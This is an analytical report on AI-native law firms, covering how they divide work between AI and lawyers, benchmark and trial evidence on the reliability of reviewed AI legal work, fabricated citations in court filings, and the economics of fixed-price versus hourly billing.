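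A client's choice between Omnilex's software and its law firm determines who exercises legal judgement and takes responsibility for the work. Omnilex's *Win the matter, not the admin*, which advertises the software to law firms, says that "the judgement and the responsibility stay with you". In the law firm, Omnilex's own lawyer takes on the judgement and the responsibility. The law firm's website and the software pages both list Swatch Group and Bayer as customers, so a visitor to the law firm's website could easily conclude that the two companies had hired Omnilex for legal advice. Some customers may buy both products, but Omnilex publishes no breakdown of customers by product.

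Omnilex's other figures also make sense only if they describe use of its software. It claims to process more than half a million cases a year and names four lawyers who supervise its AI. If those four reviewed every case, each would review more than 125,000 a year, or about 500 every working day. Customers' own staff must be handling nearly all of them.

Omnilex describes its legal casework for one named client, the ASGA Pension Fund, which provides occupational pensions for small and medium-sized Swiss businesses. When a member claims an invalidity benefit, the file runs to more than 1,000 pages of medical records and letters. The AI splits the file into its original documents, checks them against the law and the fund's policies, and builds a timeline of events. It also flags contradictions and escalates some claims to Omnilex's lawyers for review. A lawyer signs off every recommendation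 before it goes to the fund. For claims the AI does not escalate, it is unclear from this description whether the lawyer reads the medical records or only the recommendation.

Omnilex reports that ASGA now rejects 2% of the claims it used to pay, saving $11.24 million a year. That is exactly 2% of the $562 million the fund pays out annually, so Omnilex probably multiplied the two numbers rather than adding up the rejected claims. It describes the rejections as rightful but gives no figures on appeals. If a lawyer approves a wrong recommendation too quickly, someone who is too ill or injured to work could lose an income.

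### The five firms in the Chambers guide

Omnilex's arrangement is one of several. In his July 2026 guide for Chambers, Wooff sorts AI law firms into four types, with five firms as examples.

| Firm | Wooff's type | Who prepares the work | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | Full AI law firm | AI, from documents the user uploads | The user, with a lawyer overseeing |
| Covenant | Data-driven boutique | AI, by answering set questions | AI models, and a lawyer when they flag an issue |
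| Three Points Law | Senior-led fractional firm | Senior lawyers using AI | The same senior lawyers |
| Pierson Ferdinand | AI-powered partnership | Partners using AI | Partners |
| Norm Law | AI-powered partnership | An AI agent | A senior associate, under a partner |

Garfield, which helps people and businesses in Britain recover small debts, gives clients the least contact with lawyers. Someone with an unpaid invoice can log on at any hour, upload the documents and have the software draft a letter, which goes out once the user approves it. The user never speaks to a lawyer. Philip Young, a co-founder, reviews what the AI writes and handles escalations and unusual cases. Small debts suit this approach because so many of the claims are alike. But Young wants to serve companies with thousands of debts as well as sole traders with one, and at that volume Garfield would need more reviewers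 or would have to give each letter less attention.

Covenant reviews the long documents that private-market investors receive before they put money into a fund or company. It asks about 150 questions of each document and puts the answers in a standard structure, which its AI models then check. When they flag an issue, a lawyer reads the document and makes a judgement. The client can take only the analysis or hire Covenant's lawyers to handle the deal. Asking the same questions every time makes investments easy to compare and unanswered questions easy to spot. However, the AI may never flag an unusual clause that none of the questions covers, and a lawyer would then have no reason to look for it. Omnilex, by comparison, promises that a lawyer will review every matter.

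At Three Points Law, the lawyer stays involved throughout. Simon Leaf and Tom Murray, both formerly of the London firm Mishcon de Reya, advise young technology companies much as a part-time in-house lawyer would. They use Legora and similar tools. Leaf estimates that AI gets "about 65–75% of the way there" and says it often lacks context about the client, which the lawyer supplies. He also says that one of his lawyers can handle matters that would need three or four people at a big firm. These estimates are consistent if checking the AI's work takes no time, because a lawyer left with 25–35% of the work could do roughly three to four times as much. So either the checking is very quick, or some of the saving comes from having fewer people to coordinate.

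At Norm Law, the AI starts work before any lawyer does. As its chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, describes the process to Wooff, a company's legal department emails an assignment straight to an AI agent, which completes it. A senior associate reviews and improves the result, then sends it to the client or directly to the other side. A partner is ultimately responsible for the deal. At Omnilex, by contrast, a lawyer defines the question in writing before the AI starts. Norm Law's approach is faster when the request is clear. But if the client has asked for the wrong thing, the associate finds out only when the draft arrives, and the mistake can do real harm if the associate misses it because the draft looks convincing.

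### Whether the firms still need associates

Pierson Ferdinand and Norm Law both want the work of large commercial firms, but they disagree about who should do it. Pierson Ferdinand opened in 2024 with 130 lawyers and employs no associates, an approach covered in Law360's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates*. Michael Pierson argues that when AI does the juniors' work, partners can work directly with the software and clients get more personal attention. An experienced lawyer checks the draft, and no information is lost in a handoff between the person who read the contract and the person who advises on it.

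Schmidtberger thinks giving partners every task is a waste of partners, and compares it to hunting ducks with an elephant gun. AI drafts quickly, but somebody has to read the drafts, fix the ordinary mistakes and keep the documents moving. A partner who does this has less time for strategy. He argues that a firm with nobody between the AI and the partners is "losing all the efficiency of the AI".

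Each view suits the way the firm charges, so neither the founder nor the chairman is a neutral judge of the other's design. Pierson Ferdinand bills most clients by the hour, so an hour a partner spends checking a routine draft brings in money. Norm Law charges by the deal, so the same hour is a cost, and the firm gains by giving the work to someone cheaper.

The answer probably also depends on the matter. For the start-up's server contract, one experienced lawyer can read the document, check the AI's 12 findings and call the founders, and an associate would only be another person to brief. The purchase of a company may involve hundreds of contracts and several teams on the other side. AI can summarise all the contracts overnight, but a partner who checks every summary will soon hold up the deal. Wooff reports no figures on costs, speed or mistakes to support either firm's approach.

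Their positions are also closer than they look, because AI has taken over the work of the most junior lawyers at both firms. Norm Law wants associates who can already tell a good draft from a bad one, and Schmidtberger specifies a *senior* associate.

### How junior lawyers learn judgement

Large firms have traditionally taught judgement by correcting junior lawyers' work. For example, an associate marks up a supplier's contract, and a partner changes half the comments and explains why the liability cap matters more than the notice period. After enough contracts, the associate can tell which terms matter most without help.

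Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* that junior work has always been both billable work and training, and that automating it leaves associates with no real material to train on. He expects newcomers to find it very hard to get in if firms come to consist of partners and AI agents.

The evidence so far is mostly about jobs. Axios cites a 2025 report on the legal market which found that firms had slowed associate hiring or shrunk their summer programmes, the well-paid internships through which they recruit. Axios also reports that the international firm Clifford Chance announced job cuts in 2025 and gave its growing use of AI as a reason, but does not say how many of the jobs were lawyers' jobs. Fewer junior posts would mean fewer people in training, but this evidence cannot show whether the remaining associates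 are learning less.

Tiffany Tucker, who runs career development at the same university's law school, is more hopeful. She says AI may create new legal jobs and that students who can use it are becoming more attractive to employers. She and Guggenberger could both be right, because skill with AI tools may well get a graduate hired without teaching them to notice that a contract has no right of termination.

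Stephen Candelmo practised law for 29 years before founding Paralex, which serves small businesses and uses AI for intake and first drafts. In *Lessons learned from an AI-first law firm* (Runyon, 2026), he says his greatest worry is who will teach the next generation to think. A junior lawyer working quickly may look through the AI's draft and trust it because it looks complete, without noticing that an important term is missing, and no senior colleague is there to explain why that term matters. This is one founder's observation, and nobody has measured the effect at Paralex, but it deserves more weight than most of what founders say because it does not help his business.

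Paralex's way of working may make the problem worse. According to Runyon, the lawyers who do well there like high volume and clean execution, and do not mind having no lasting client relationships. They see many contracts but seldom learn what happened to the companies that signed them. A lawyer who has watched a client struggle to get out of a two-year renewal will read the next renewal clause differently. Runyon thinks the profession may split into a small group of trusted advisers and a larger group of technicians who process AI output.

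Candelmo proposes adding a second layer of AI tools that would review the first system's output as a senior lawyer would, flagging gaps and giving the junior annotated feedback. Such a tool could be patient and always available, which partners often are not. But it would have to catch what the first system missed, and if both miss the same errors, the junior will learn to miss them too. For now, Candelmo advises young lawyers to seek out senior ones.

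The firms in Wooff's guide have even less of an answer to how junior lawyers will be trained. Schmidtberger says Norm Law wants its "autonomous associates" to keep learning along with its human lawyers, and that it is building knowledge of clients into the software so the firm keeps it permanently. This protects the firm when a lawyer leaves, but does little to explain how a beginner would become one of its senior associates. Pierson Ferdinand and Three Points Law rely on lawyers who are already senior. They can hire lawyers trained at other firms only as long as those firms keep training them, and the large firms have the same reasons to automate junior work.

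David Simon, a partner at the American firm Foley & Lardner who also teaches law, tells Runyon that before turning to AI, lawyers should ask which mental task they are handing over at each step. With the server contract, a firm could have a junior read the whole document and list its problems before opening the AI's findings, then go through the differences with a senior lawyer. The junior would get practice at finding what is missing, and the firm would get another check on the AI. This would take several hours of two people's time, which a fixed-price firm could not bill to the client.

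## How reliable the checked work is

The quality of a reviewed AI draft depends on how many mistakes the AI makes and how many of them the lawyer catches. No published study appears to have compared finished work from an AI-native law firm with the same work from a conventional one. Researchers have instead tested AI working alone and run experiments with law students. Court records show what happens when lawyers file an AI's mistakes.

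### AI working alone

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) collects the best published scores on six tests of legal AI.

| Test | Task | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Legal reasoning questions | Share of correct answers | 89% in October 2026, up from about 64% in early 2023 |
| Legal Research Bench | Legal research | Share of tasks that meet every requirement | 55% in October 2026, up from 48% in July |
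| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Whole legal matters | Share of tasks that meet every requirement | 25% in October 2026, up from about 7% in May |
| ContractBench | Contract review | Partial credit | 58% |
| LegalReasonBench | Long legal problems | Partial credit | 51%, with no matter completed in full |
| RedlineBench | Contract negotiation | Partial credit | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, the company behind the last three tests, but they also conclude from the other three that AI does well on single legal tasks and does not yet reliably finish long ones.

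Part of the gap between 89% and 25% comes from the scoring. In the contract-work version of its benchmark, Harvey fails an AI agent that misses a single necessary edit or warning sign. An independent evaluation cited by Zhang and colleagues found that the best plain model met about 83% of the individual requirements on Harvey's benchmark. If a task had ten requirements and the AI had an independent 83% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 16% of the time. A lawyer would have to notice what was missing, but could then often add it in a few minutes.

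RedlineBench is the benchmark closest to what many AI law firms sell. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reports that Crosby, itself an AI-native law firm, launched it with micro1. The test simulates negotiations over online software between a young supplier and much larger customers. For each of four turns, lawyers wrote their own contract changes and the criteria for marking the AI's version. Three language models then mark that version by majority vote. According to micro1, GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 50.5% overall but only 30.3% on the opening turn, where the lawyers agreed most about which terms mattered.

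The models also accepted too many of the other side's changes. They passed 80–99% of the criteria that called for accepting a change, but only 6–50% of those that called for rejecting one. A client could lose protection this way even if no clause looked wrong. The models' edits averaged 318 to 518 characters, compared with 101 for the lawyers' edits, so a reviewer would have more text to read.

No lawyer took this test, however. The lawyers' own changes set the standard, and because the lawyers agreed with each other less in the later turns, another competent lawyer would probably also score well below 100%. The results may become outdated quickly, since the best score on Harvey's benchmark more than tripled in five months.

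AI has also done poorly at the last check before signing, in which a lawyer looks for misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent wording. *ContractScrub* tested models on contracts that experienced lawyers wrote with such errors in them. The test had 3,014 items in 44 contracts (*Thomson*, 2026), and only one model found more than 60% of the errors on average across the categories. Software ought to be good at this tedious work, and the result is worrying for a firm that relies on AI to proofread an AI's draft.

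Spotting problems may be harder for AI than drafting, and an AI-native firm needs to do both. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model for Japanese law that scored 83% for correctly writing a list of agreed terms into contracts. The model found only 24% of the points on a checklist drawn from official commentary when it reviewed single clauses sent by the other side. The drafting test used six contracts, and the largest commercial models may do much better.

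Most of these tests have no score for human lawyers. *Parthenon Law* (2026) notes that nobody has run a controlled trial of human lawyers on the 1,251 matters in Harvey's benchmark, so it treats perfect work as the lawyer's standard, which real lawyers do not always meet.

One company, the contract review software seller Ivo, did make a direct comparison. It had each of 19 real contracts marked up by its own tool, by Claude for Word and by a senior lawyer at one of the top 25 American firms. Three lawyers scored the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Ivo found its tool "nearly indistinguishable" from the human lawyer. Blind scoring makes this better evidence than a testimonial, but Ivo designed the study, and a different lawyer might have done better or worse.

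### Law students working with AI

The randomised trials all used law students, and the early ones used AI that is now out of date. In Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, students did four realistic legal tasks, including drafting a contract, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds* reports that 60 students took part and that using GPT-4 saved 12–32% of the time, depending on the task.

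*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two tools from 2024: Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons through a problem first. The sample was 127 students, according to *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* (Werner, 2025). This time both tools significantly improved quality, while the time savings were much as before, at 12–37% according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

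Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that in a later trial with about 100 students, those who used AI to combine legal sources did 50–70% better than those who did not, and finished sooner. They also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI. At the end, all the students revised their memos with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. At firms that use AI at several stages, a lawyer who fixes a draft and then runs it through the software again may therefore undo some of the good work.

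*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to a reviewing lawyer's job. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The trial gave 66 law students real files from Los Angeles and up to ten minutes to review each one. Every student used a checklist to mark each requirement as satisfied or not. One group also saw an AI tool's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file.

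Students with AI took 25.9% less time per requirement and were 6.0% more accurate. They caught most of the tool's wrong recommendations but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. They gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by over-relying on it. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and a newer one would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the students had a checklist of exactly what to look for. A lawyer reviewing an unfamiliar contract has to work out what might be missing, which the trial did not test.

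### Mistakes that survive review

Invented court cases are the best-known failure. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about them. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A smaller British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

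The total is still rising, but new cases seem to be appearing more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held last December. Charlotin has evidently kept finding older cases, so the counts for recent quarters may also grow. He attributes the decline largely to better AI and does not consider fabrication a major problem.

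That is plausible, because the technology has improved a lot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time, even though they looked up sources first, but those were earlier products. Charlotin's count is also a poor measure of how often lawyers make this mistake. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

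Misread cases are harder to catch than invented ones. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that when a brief cites a real case for something the case does not support, a citation search will still find the case. Someone has to read the case to catch the error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US federal appeals court said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

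Such a mistake can survive a correction, as it did in Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a new version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. Brinsa adds that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

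Other lawyers have relied on checks that never took place. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight filings contained nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who used the AI believed it was connected to the firm's legal database and checked citations. In another Delaware case, three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court did not fine the local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute. A lawyer's name on a document is therefore weak evidence that the lawyer had time to read it.

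These are all court cases, but many AI-native firms, such as General Legal, mostly review contracts. In that work, the more likely failures are a missed clause or advice that does not suit the client. Giving the AI background on the client may not be enough to prevent unsuitable advice. In RedlineBench, the models had a brief on the deal and a playbook of the client's preferred terms, but micro1 scored them at only 45–52% on the criteria for following the commercial context.

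Errors in litigation come to light sooner than errors in contracts because an opponent has a reason to look for them. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's lawyer spotted six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The papers eventually contained 23 fake citations. Court filings are usually public, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. Contracts are mostly private, and no database lists the clauses they should contain. If a mistake favours the other side, that side may notice it and keep quiet. The client may not find out until something goes wrong years later, if at all.

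The Los Angeles default judgments suggest how many errors can go unnoticed when no opponent responds. Defendants there respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. Conventional human review had missed these errors, so work done without AI is not error-free either.

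### How many mistakes reach clients

The number of errors that reach clients depends on both the AI's drafting and the lawyer's review. In an invented example, an AI writes 100 contracts and 10 of them contain a serious error. The reviewing lawyer catches 80% of those errors, so eight contracts get fixed and two reach clients with the error.

In general, let p be the share of drafts with a serious error and r the share of those errors that review catches. The share of delivered work with a serious error is then

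p(1 − r).

In the example, this is 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02, or 2%. A conventional firm also has a p and an r, because associates make mistakes and partners miss some of them. An AI-native firm is at least as reliable as a conventional one if its p(1 − r) is no higher, even if its first drafts are worse.

Shorter reviews may lower r. A lawyer with an hour can read the whole contract, follow the cross-references and compare the terms with what the client asked for, but one with 15 minutes may read only the clauses that the AI has flagged. If r falls from 80% to 50% in the invented example, five faulty contracts reach clients instead of two. Better AI may not make up for this. If it halves p to 5% but r is still 50%, 2.5% of the contracts go out with a serious error, slightly more than the original 2%. A lower p probably also lowers r, since a lawyer who has just read 50 clean drafts has little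 reason to expect a problem in the next one.

The Los Angeles study gives a rough idea of what hurried review can miss. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on a case, and the files in the study averaged about 55 pages. The court rejected none of 92 sampled requests, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. In the trial, students rejected 73% of the cases with such defects without AI and 82% with it. The students had more than twice as long per case, but they also had fresh training and a checklist, so the extra time explains only part of the difference from the court. Both percentages are based on only 11 defective cases.

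A firm that charges a fixed price has a strong incentive to cut review time, because it keeps the money it saves. *Parthenon Law* calculates that its AI system costs $0.81 per matter, against an estimated $4,399 for a human lawyer, before anyone reviews the work. When drafting is that cheap, the lawyer's review is most of the cost of the job.

A second check can help only if it catches mistakes the first one missed. In the invented example, a second reviewer who caught half of the remaining errors would reduce the number of faulty contracts from two to one. A second AI tool that tends to miss the same mistakes as the first could leave both contracts faulty.

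### What the firms publish

Moritz, which is backed by Y Combinator, claims on its Y Combinator page (*Moritz*) that AI does 80% of the work and that clients pay lawyers for the final 20%, with an average turnaround of four hours. Simon Leaf's estimate for the tools at Three Points Law is lower, at 65–75%.

Both figures describe how much of the job AI does, so they are little help in estimating how many mistakes remain. A contract that is 80% finished can still have its worst error in the finished part. Moritz's page also says that a lawyer "reviews 20%", which probably refers to the share of the labour. If it instead meant that the lawyer read only a fifth of each document, r could be as low as 20%, assuming errors were spread evenly and the lawyer caught every one in that fifth.

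If the 80% figure refers to time saved, it is more than twice the largest saving measured in the trials, 37%. Those trials used older AI and students who were new to the tools, while Moritz has experienced lawyers and can reuse templates, so it may well save more. But a lawyer who finishes a ten-hour job in two has much less time to find what the AI left out. The four-hour turnaround doesn't show how thoroughly the work is checked, because Y Combinator does not say how much of that time a lawyer spends reading.

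The same page quotes satisfied customers, one of whom says that Moritz found mistakes in earlier work by other law firms. This is believable, because a second look at any firm's contracts would probably find mistakes. But Moritz chose which customers to quote, and a customer without a legal background can judge speed and price much better than whether a clause is missing.

No AI-native law firm appears to have published an audited error rate or a record of malpractice claims. Crosby has done more than most by helping to create a public test, RedlineBench, but it measures general AI models rather than the contracts that Crosby's lawyers approve and send out. Large conventional firms do not normally publish their error rates either, but many have done decades of work, and clients and insurers have had time to discover the mistakes. Most of the AI firms opened in 2025 or later, and many of the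 contracts they have reviewed have not yet faced a dispute, so even a spotless claims record would be weak evidence of reliability. An outside audit could assess reliability much sooner by having experienced lawyers recheck a random sample of delivered contracts from both kinds of firm, without knowing which firm had done the work.

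## How a fixed price works

A firm that charges a fixed price has to set it before anyone knows how long the work will take. The firm loses money or cuts the lawyer's review short if the price is too low, and loses the client if it is too high. General Legal, a young firm that reviews contracts for $500, publishes its prices, and one of its founders has described the costs behind them.

### Setting the price

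The firm first defines what the client will get. General Legal offers to review and negotiate a contract that someone else has drafted. According to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod General Legal Hits $11.5m Funding in 3 Months* (2026), the price covers every turn (one side's round of changes) "all the way to signature". A firm that priced only the first turn could charge again each time the other side replied.

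The firm then estimates the lawyer's hours and the cost of running the AI. In Artificial Lawyer's *How Do AI-Native Law Firms Work?* (2026), co-founder JP Mohler says a traditional firm spends eight to ten hours on a master services agreement, which sets the general terms for repeated business between two companies. He says General Legal's lawyers spend about 2.2 hours, including all rounds of revision and an occasional call with the other side. That would save 73–78% of the time, close to the 80% he claims, though both estimates of hours are his own.

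The price must also allow for overruns, because a few very slow jobs can raise the average time well above the usual time. Suppose eight out of ten contracts take 1.5 hours each and the other two take five. The average is 2.2 hours, so a firm that based its price on the usual 1.5 would underestimate its lawyers' time by about a third.

Finally, the firm lists what the price leaves out. G2's *General Legal Reviews*, a listing on a software review site, gives General Legal's prices as $250 for up to three pages, $500 for four to 50 pages, $10 a page for longer contracts and $2,000 for drafting a new one. A 120-page contract would cost $1,200. (Legal IT Insider starts the $500 band at three pages, but Mohler also puts three-page agreements at $250.) General Legal has handled a few small asset purchase agreements, in which a start-up sells everything it owns, and Mohler says it charged more than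 $500 for those. Page count is a crude guide to difficulty, since a short contract can contain a ruinous promise, but both sides can check it before a lawyer reads anything.

The firm's margin on a job is then

margin = F − A − h × c,

where F is the fee, A is the cost of the AI, h is the number of hours the lawyers work and c is what each of those hours costs the firm.

### An invented example

Suppose a task takes a lawyer 10 hours without AI. The firm bills $800 an hour, and each hour costs it $300. It charges the client $8,000, spends $3,000 and keeps $5,000.

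AI now cuts the task to three hours. If the firm still bills by the hour, it charges only $2,400 and keeps $1,500, assuming the client pays for the AI separately. If it has instead agreed a fixed price of $5,000 and spends $100 on AI, its margin is

$5,000 − $100 − 3 × $300 = $4,000.

The firm breaks even at about 16 hours of its lawyers' time, which at $300 an hour uses up the remaining $4,900.

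| Hours worked | Client's bill at $800 an hour | Firm's margin, hourly | Firm's margin at a fixed $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2,400 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| 6 | $4,800 | $3,000 | $3,100 |
| 10 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $1,900 |
| 16 | $12,800 | $8,000 | $100 |
| 20 | $16,000 | $10,000 | −$1,100 |

### Who gains from faster work

Under hourly billing, the client gets the whole benefit of faster work. In the example, the bill falls by $5,600 and the firm's margin by $3,500. Vajpei and Mishra call this a misaligned incentive, because a firm that works more slowly earns more. Under the fixed price, the firm keeps $300 for every hour it saves. The client pays $3,000 less than the old bill of $8,000, but more than twice what three hours would cost at the hourly rate. A client would do best with a firm that used AI fully and still billed by the hour, but that firm would have little financial reason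 to speed up.

An hourly firm can protect its margin by raising its rates. To keep making $5,000 on three hours of work, the firm in the example would have to charge about $1,967 an hour. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) doubts that clients are ready for a $2,000 hourly bill from an associate, even for work that used to take ten hours. But rates are rising fast. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) puts the increase for the 100 highest-grossing American firms at 9.8% in the first quarter of 2026. If rates rose that much every year and costs stayed the same, the firm would take nearly ten years to get from $800 to $1,967.

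The firm can also sell the seven hours it has saved to another client and earn as much per hour as before. That was fairly easy in 2025, because the average firm's billable hours grew by 1.9%, according to Thomson Reuters. Some of the hours AI removes never brought in money anyway, because firms collect on average only 85.6% of the value of their associates' time and write off the rest. If that share applied to the ten-hour task, AI could remove almost an hour and a half before the firm lost any income. This helps explain how large firms could buy AI tools, keep billing by the hour and still increase their profits by an average of 13% in 2025. Hourly billing becomes a serious problem for them when AI saves more time than they can resell.

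The fixed-price firm needs more work too. Its $4,000 fee is less than the $5,000 the hourly firm made before AI, so it earns more only if it has enough clients to fill the saved time. Three such jobs would take nine hours and bring in $12,000.

Ryan Walker, another of General Legal's founders, helped build CoCounsel, an early AI assistant for lawyers. LawNext reports that he was dissatisfied because clients' rates kept rising even as the tools improved. A fixed price does not solve this by itself, since the firm can keep the savings unless it competes on price or decides to share them. Mohler predicted in March 2026 that the price of some master services agreements would fall over the following 18 months as the lawyer's time dropped from 2.2 hours to 30 or 40 minutes. He also expected General Legal's margins to approach those of a software company, so the firm does not plan to pass on the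 whole saving.

### Overruns and difficult matters

In the example, each extra hour costs the client $800 under hourly billing and the firm $300 under a fixed price. The firm can usually bear an overrun more easily than a start-up with one important contract, because the firm does many similar jobs and can offset a slow one with several quick ones.

But the number of hours depends partly on the other side, whose lawyers may send back six rounds of changes instead of two. Mohler says that when General Legal replies within an hour, the other side sometimes feels obliged to speed up too. Faster replies shorten the wait but not necessarily the lawyer's work, since they can contain just as many objections.

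Clients with difficult matters also have more reason to choose a fixed price. Compared with a rate of $800 an hour, the $5,000 fee is cheaper for any job that takes more than six and a quarter hours. A client may know that its supplier argues over every clause, while the firm sees only an ordinary-looking contract. Clients with easy contracts may go to an hourly firm or use AI themselves. Economists call this adverse selection. The best-known example is insurance, where people who expect to claim are the most eager to buy.

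The firm can end up losing money if clients with easy jobs leave. If half its jobs take three hours and half take 20, it makes an average profit of $1,450 per job. Without the three-hour jobs, it loses $1,100 on each remaining job. Raising the price might drive away still more of the easy work.

Firms can protect themselves by basing the price on features they can see in advance, such as the contract's type and length, or by reading the document before they quote. They can include a set number of turns in the price and charge for any more, or handle all of a client's contracts so that the client cannot send only the hard ones. Agreeing explicitly on any change of scope, as Omnilex promises to do, protects both sides if the job differs from what the client described.

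Most of these safeguards shift part of the risk back to the client. If a $5,000 price includes two turns but the negotiation usually takes four, the client will usually owe more than $5,000. General Legal's promise to cover every turn with no surprise fees is worth more to a client than a lower price with a long list of exclusions.

### When a firm does too little

The $300 that the fixed-price firm saves on every hour gives it a reason to improve the software, but also to skim the contract. Hourly billing instead tempts firms to pad their hours, since every unnecessary hour adds $500 to the margin. Clients can question those hours because they appear on the bill, and according to Thomson Reuters, companies' chief lawyers now scrutinize every line and demand detailed budgets. A client who pays a fixed price usually gets no record of the lawyer's time, so it would be hard for them to notice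 a review that was too short.

The promise to keep working until signature gives the firm some reason to do the first markup carefully, because a careless one can lead to more rounds of negotiation later. But it also gives the lawyer a reason to concede, since the firm receives $500 whether it wins the argument over liability or drops it, and dropping it is quicker. A client can guard against this by listing the terms the lawyer may not concede without asking.

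Speed guarantees may add to the pressure. In its launch announcement on Y Combinator, General Legal guaranteed each turn within three hours. Mohler puts an entire average contract at 2.2 hours, so the guarantee need not mean a hasty review, but it leaves little spare time when several contracts arrive at once.

Clients can specify the review in the agreement. It could require a named lawyer to read the whole contract and explain each proposed change, and require the firm to correct its mistakes without charge. A company that sends hundreds of contracts could also pay an outside lawyer to recheck a few at random. A start-up with two contracts a year could not justify that expense and would have to rely more on the firm's reputation and professional duties.

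### What the firms charge

The firms in Wooff's guide divide these risks very differently. General Legal, which is not in the guide, charges a price per contract, the simplest of the five pricing arrangements below.

| Firm | What the client pays | Who bears an overrun |
|---|---|---|
| General Legal | $500 for most standard contracts up to 50 pages | The firm, through to signature |
| Norm Law | A fee for each deal | The firm, within the agreed scope |
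| Three Points Law | A fixed monthly retainer | The firm, within the agreed scope |
| Covenant | A fixed fee for document review, hourly rates for other legal work | The firm for the review, the client for the rest |
| Pierson Ferdinand | Mostly hourly rates, lower than large firms' | The client |

A fee per deal is much riskier for a firm than a fee per contract, because a company purchase can drag on or collapse for reasons the lawyers do not control. Wooff says Norm Law charges only by the deal, though the firm's announcement of John Budetti's appointment left room for some hourly billing. He does not say what the firm charges if a deal fails, or whether the fee changes when a deal grows. Norm Law has no public price list like General Legal's, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk it accepts.

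A firm that charges a monthly retainer doesn't know how much work the client will send. If it charged $5,000 a month for tasks like the invented one, each costing it $1,000, it would break even at five tasks a month and lose money on any more. A retainer gives the client an incentive to ask about everything, which can be good for a young company that would otherwise avoid calling its lawyer, but it also gives the firm an incentive to answer slowly or briefly. A limit on the number of tasks, reviewed every few months, would protect the firm, and an agreed response time would protect the client.

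Covenant's co-founder Jen Berrent tells Wooff that the firm sees the billable hour as a "supplement". This is sensible because its software applies the same questions to every document, while the course of a negotiation is hard to predict. However, the firm may gain if its review finds problems that need hourly work. Clients have some protection because they can take the analysis to another lawyer.

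*The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) puts Covenant's reviews of investment fund agreements at roughly 90% below traditional prices. It gives no price in dollars, but 90% off the $8,000 in the invented example is $800. After $100 of AI costs, the firm could pay for only about two hours and 20 minutes of a lawyer's time without losing money. A discount that large probably depends on the firm's lawyers not studying every page.

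Pierson Ferdinand bills most clients by the hour at a lower rate, so they still bear the risk of an overrun, though it also accepts other arrangements. Lex Generalis, a small firm that venture capitalists founded to advise young technology companies, does something similar. The Global Legal Post reports that it charges about $400 to $700 an hour and also offers fixed prices. Its chief executive, Cathryn Paine, calls charging by the hour "broken". A low hourly rate can still be the better deal for a client with a short question, because a fixed price includes an allowance for other clients' difficult cases.

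### Hourly estimates under another name

Whitney Stefko of Ford objects that most flat fees are still based on an hourly model and that regular firms offer them too. She told Law360 that her team had met many companies calling themselves AI-native and found mostly people using AI.

She is right that most fixed prices are based on hours. Even General Legal's margin depends on the 2.2 hours its lawyers spend, and Mohler expects prices to fall when the hours do. The firm's choice of estimate is what matters to the client. A conventional firm could bill the invented ten-hour task at a fixed price of $8,000, based on $800 an hour. This would protect the client against an overrun. But if the firm then used AI and finished in three hours, it would keep $7,000, and the client would have paid for seven hours that nobody worked. A fixed price based on how long the job took before AI can therefore be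 a worse deal than an hourly bill.

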